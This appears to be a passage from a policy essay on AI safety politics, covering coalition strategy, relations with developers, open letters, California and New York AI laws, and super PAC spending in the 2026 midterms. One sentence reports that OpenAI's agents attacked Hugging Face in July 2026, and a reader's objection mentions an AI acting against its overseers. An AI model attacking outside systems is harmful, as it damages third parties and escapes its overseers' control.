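| Frontier developers | Freedom to build and a single national set of rules | A ban on their main product |
| Developers' staff | Protection for people who report dangers | Rules that would end their research |

Nearly all of these groups could support a law that makes developers disclose their safety tests and accidents and protects employees who report dangers. They would want different information, though, since artists want to know what a company trained its model on, while security officials want to know whether spies have stolen the model. Most would also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which developers generally resist.

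Hardly anyone except the researchers worried about extinction starts out wanting a pause in AI development. National-security advocates would oppose one that applied only to the United States. Opponents of data centres might slow AI without particularly meaning to, but they would clash with construction unions, whose members build the data centres. The demands all these groups share would therefore make AI companies more open without limiting how powerful their systems become.

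This is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks AI could kill everybody. Disclosure can lead to stricter rules later, because legislators can't respond to accidents they don't know about. But a worried researcher could spend years helping to pass laws on chatbots and copyright without affecting the danger that brought her into politics.

### Keeping developers as friends

In 2022 many people who feared advanced AI were on very good terms with the people building it. The blogger Scott Alexander compared this to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), which carries his essays, opens its August episode by suggesting that the activists should be more hostile, perhaps by campaigning for burdensome regulation.

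Alexander then gave reasons to hold back. As Grace summarises them, a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow it in the United States, leaving people elsewhere to decide how it turned out. Criticism would also mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would develop advanced AI first. And a company that regards safety researchers as enemies might stop employing them.

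Friendship with developers did bring some benefits. Developers hired safety researchers and copied one another's safety policies, and Anthropic became a rich ally of people who want stricter laws. But good relations didn't prevent the race that followed ChatGPT's release, a few months after the essay, or make the industry as a whole welcome regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became one of the largest donors to a campaign for light regulation. We can't tell whether a more hostile movement would have got more from the companies or lost its access to them.

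Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, used to work in environmental policy and thinks the friendly approach was a mistake. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says he learned from climate campaigning that activists shouldn't trust an industry or let it set the narrative. Other critics worry about "safetywashing", in which a company uses its safety research to look responsible while building more powerful models as fast as before.

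The choice between working with AI companies and opposing them is less stark than it was in 2022, because the companies now disagree in public about regulation. An activist can accept Anthropic's support for a disclosure law and still campaign against its next training run. But a group that depends on a developer for much of its budget will find it hard to support a law that would shut the developer down.

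### A shared fight against concentrated power

Some advocates of a broad alliance think the quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms is politically unimportant. They blame all the harms on the power of a few companies to make decisions affecting everyone without anybody's consent, whether AI is a crude imitator of human text that people trust too much or is close to becoming superintelligent. They conclude that both camps should want to slow these companies' research, counter their marketing and put them under public control. They point out that smaller coalitions have held back genetically modified crops in some regions and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

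The argument works well for the early stages of a campaign, because two groups can demand that a company publish its test results without agreeing on how AI causes harm. It works less well as a guide to what should happen afterwards. One reader of Transformer objected that an AI system acting against its overseers is a different problem from companies having too much power. The two camps may also want opposite policies, for example on whether developers should let anyone download their models.

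Climate policy is the usual precedent for this kind of alliance. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that nobody founds separate movements against heat waves and rising seas, because everyone recognises that greenhouse gases cause both. It recommends a similar "big tent" for AI, with patient organisations, simple messages and a few early victories to build momentum. The large American climate law of 2022 was possible because such organisations had spent decades developing policies and getting to know legislators.

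The climate precedent suggests that a long campaign can succeed, but AI campaigners may not have decades. Second Thoughts also says that AI has nothing like global temperature for people to measure, and that clean energy became cheap enough to win customers who didn't care about the climate, which may never happen with safe AI. Even the climate victory was fragile, since Congress cut back many of the climate law's subsidies in 2025.

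### Insiders and outsiders

The AI safety movement has often preferred private meetings with experts and officials to public campaigns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that this shuts out ordinary people. When activists rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, a few dozen to a couple of hundred people came, most of them white men. A 2025 survey cited in the article found that women are more than twice as worried about AI as men, but few women work in the field. Some newcomers who replied to the article said people in safety organisations had made them feel crazy for not expecting doom.

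Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that protests about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres would attract far more people than talk of extinction. He blames all these problems on unaccountable investors and executives with too much power. He argues that Congress will eventually pass something about AI, that organised groups will decide what it contains, and that the safety movement's concerns will be left out if it stays out of politics.

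In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would do more harm than good. A movement needs a simple, fixed demand, but experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help. The British campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different motives around one demand, but it couldn't redirect that unity to anything else. Unlike campaigners against road deaths, who can count the deaths and adjust, an AI safety movement couldn't see whether the risk of extinction was falling. Leicht expects the members' more popular grievances to take over the movement.

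He also worries that donors would undermine existing public support. Politicians listen to angry callers because they assume many other voters agree. If they learn that a foundation paid to organise the calls, they may ignore even the people who would have called anyway. An extreme act by one supporter could also discredit the rest. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, police arrested a young man who had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but news reports still connected the group to it.

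Leicht prefers many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a definite interest, such as artists or young people. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This design seems better for winning particular laws, and it avoids disagreements among ten partners. But McCoy has a strong answer on extinction, which came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in the 2025 survey. No narrow group with millions of members is likely to campaign on it, so people worried about extinction may depend on the other groups more than those groups depend on them.

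Some people who agreed with Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI have since become uneasy about how campaigners make the case. They argue that technology has been the main source of human progress, so anyone who wants to stop a technology should have an unusually good reason. Preventing extinction would be one, but the arguments that win the most support are about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, and similar arguments would have counted against many technologies that turned out well. They accept that an alliance with people who make these arguments is probably worthwhile, but say it is hard to campaign beside people without gradually adopting their beliefs, or pretending to.

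A coalition can be honest even if its members give different reasons for supporting the same bill. The risk of dishonesty is greatest when a group whose main concern is extinction runs advertisements about something else. According to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026), Public First, a political network that Anthropic helps to fund, presents itself as speaking for Americans worried about AI's effects on "kids, workers, consumers" and the economy. Those concerns are real and its donors may well share them, but an opponent can easily ask why the donors don't lead with their main one.

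The issue also risks becoming tied to one party. Another reader warned Transformer that a left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration, and that many of President Trump's supporters would be horrified by permanent mass unemployment if someone described it in terms of their own values.

### Open letters

The broadest alliance so far formed around a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

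No government adopted the prohibition. The statement was easy to sign because it didn't say who would enforce the ban or how, which Bannon and Rice would probably disagree about. It may still have made the position more respectable. Like Granovetter's rioters, some politicians may join only once enough others have. A list of famous names from both the left and the right could persuade them, but nobody has measured whether it did.

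Employees of AI developers have more direct influence, because the companies need them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking companies not to punish people who warn about risks. California gave such people legal protection the following year. The letter probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause, since a California bill had included similar protections before the letter came out.

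### What the states passed

California's first serious attempt to regulate frontier developers failed. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and would have let the state sue them if they didn't. Its supporters included AI researchers, an actors' union and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

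A year later he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. Wiener had dropped much of what the industry disliked most, including the first bill's liability rules. New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version of Assemblyman Alex Bores's RAISE Act. Illinois has also passed a similar law.

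OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, well after California and New York had passed their laws, so the attack can't explain them. The coalition deserves much of the credit, along with a governor who had promised after his veto to keep working on the subject. Because the laws were a compromise, a developer can comply with them and still train any model it likes, as long as it publishes its procedures and follows them.

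The clearest victory in Congress was defensive. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht credits genuine public opposition, which Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee helped express, and thinks safety campaigners contributed far less. Tennessee had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Child-safety groups and dozens of state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium. They could all do so without agreeing on what the states should do about AI.

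The vote closely fits the findings of Baumgartner and colleagues, because the winners were defending existing policy and had many allies in government. Some of the 99 senators cared about music, others about children and others about states' rights. It was not a vote to slow AI, and many of them would presumably oppose a limit on training.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry responded by spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), started in August 2025. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that it raised $125 million from Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and others. It backs candidates of both parties who oppose what Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*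 (2026) calls "a patchwork of state AI regulations". Public First formed a rival network to support stricter rules, and its Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

So each side's spending prompted the other to spend, as Baumgartner and colleagues would have expected. The most expensive fight was Bores's Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost in June, which shows that a coalition can spend nearly twice as much as its opponents and still lose, though it doesn't prove that the advertisements against him decided the race.

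By the general election on 3 November, AI had become unpopular enough to change the industry's tactics. The two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network in September.

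The results look contradictory if we only count winners:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit reported | 10 |

Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. If a network backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance, it would expect 42 winners even if its money changed no votes. A better test than counting wins would compare similar races with and without the network's money, but nobody seems to have published one. The network did badly in competitive races. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing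 Graham, who lost*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

Public First can claim two important allies among the winners. Wiener will represent California in the House of Representatives, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, will represent a Colorado district. But its other choices may have lost it support. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, note that one of its committees spent over $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, defeat a progressive challenger. Progressives are among the politicians most hostile to AI companies, so the safety campaign used an AI company's money to oppose a potential ally.

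The main result was a Democratic wave, which neither network caused. Miller and colleagues give examples of Democrats who won by campaigning against data centres, including Gina Hinojosa, the next governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. But Democrats gained ground nationwide, and the president's party usually loses seats at midterms. HR NEWS adds that anger about data centres is more about electricity bills than abstract fears about AI.

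Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. But before the election, HR NEWS reported that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes. People probably give AI more weight when a pollster asks about it directly than when they compare it with prices or health care. Public concern about AI gave the winners a popular subject to campaign on, and a year of cyberattacks and new data centres did more to create that concern than either network's advertisements.

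### What Congress can do under a likely veto

The new Democratic majority in the House could pass a bill to regulate AI developers, but most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach the president. Trump, who stays in office until January 2029, would probably veto any bill he thought would slow AI down. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A party with 240 House seats would need 50 votes from the other party even if all its own members voted to override.

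Trump does sign some laws about AI. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. The House had passed it 409 to 2. A bill on children's use of chatbots might attract similar support. A law requiring outside audits is less likely, although Trump's own voluntary accord with six companies already includes them, so he would find them harder to call unreasonable. Amodei's proposed waiting period after training would be even harder to pass, because it is meant to slow developers down.

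The majority can also act without the president's signature. House committees can demand documents from AI companies and make their executives testify under oath. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, told the companies to expect a huge number of subpoenas. Such investigations could uncover accidents that companies have kept quiet, which would give every group in the coalition new evidence. The House can also refuse to pass a bill that overrides state laws, or insist on strong national rules in exchange for passing it.

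Such a bargain is probably the coalition's best opportunity before 2029, because developers want a single set of national rules and can't get it through Congress without Democratic votes. But it could also split the coalition. Parents' groups might accept a national law that protected children well, even if it ended California's rules on catastrophic risk. Researchers worried about extinction might make the opposite trade. In December 2025, Trump tried to weaken the states without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court. If judges strike those laws down, developers will have less reason to bargain.
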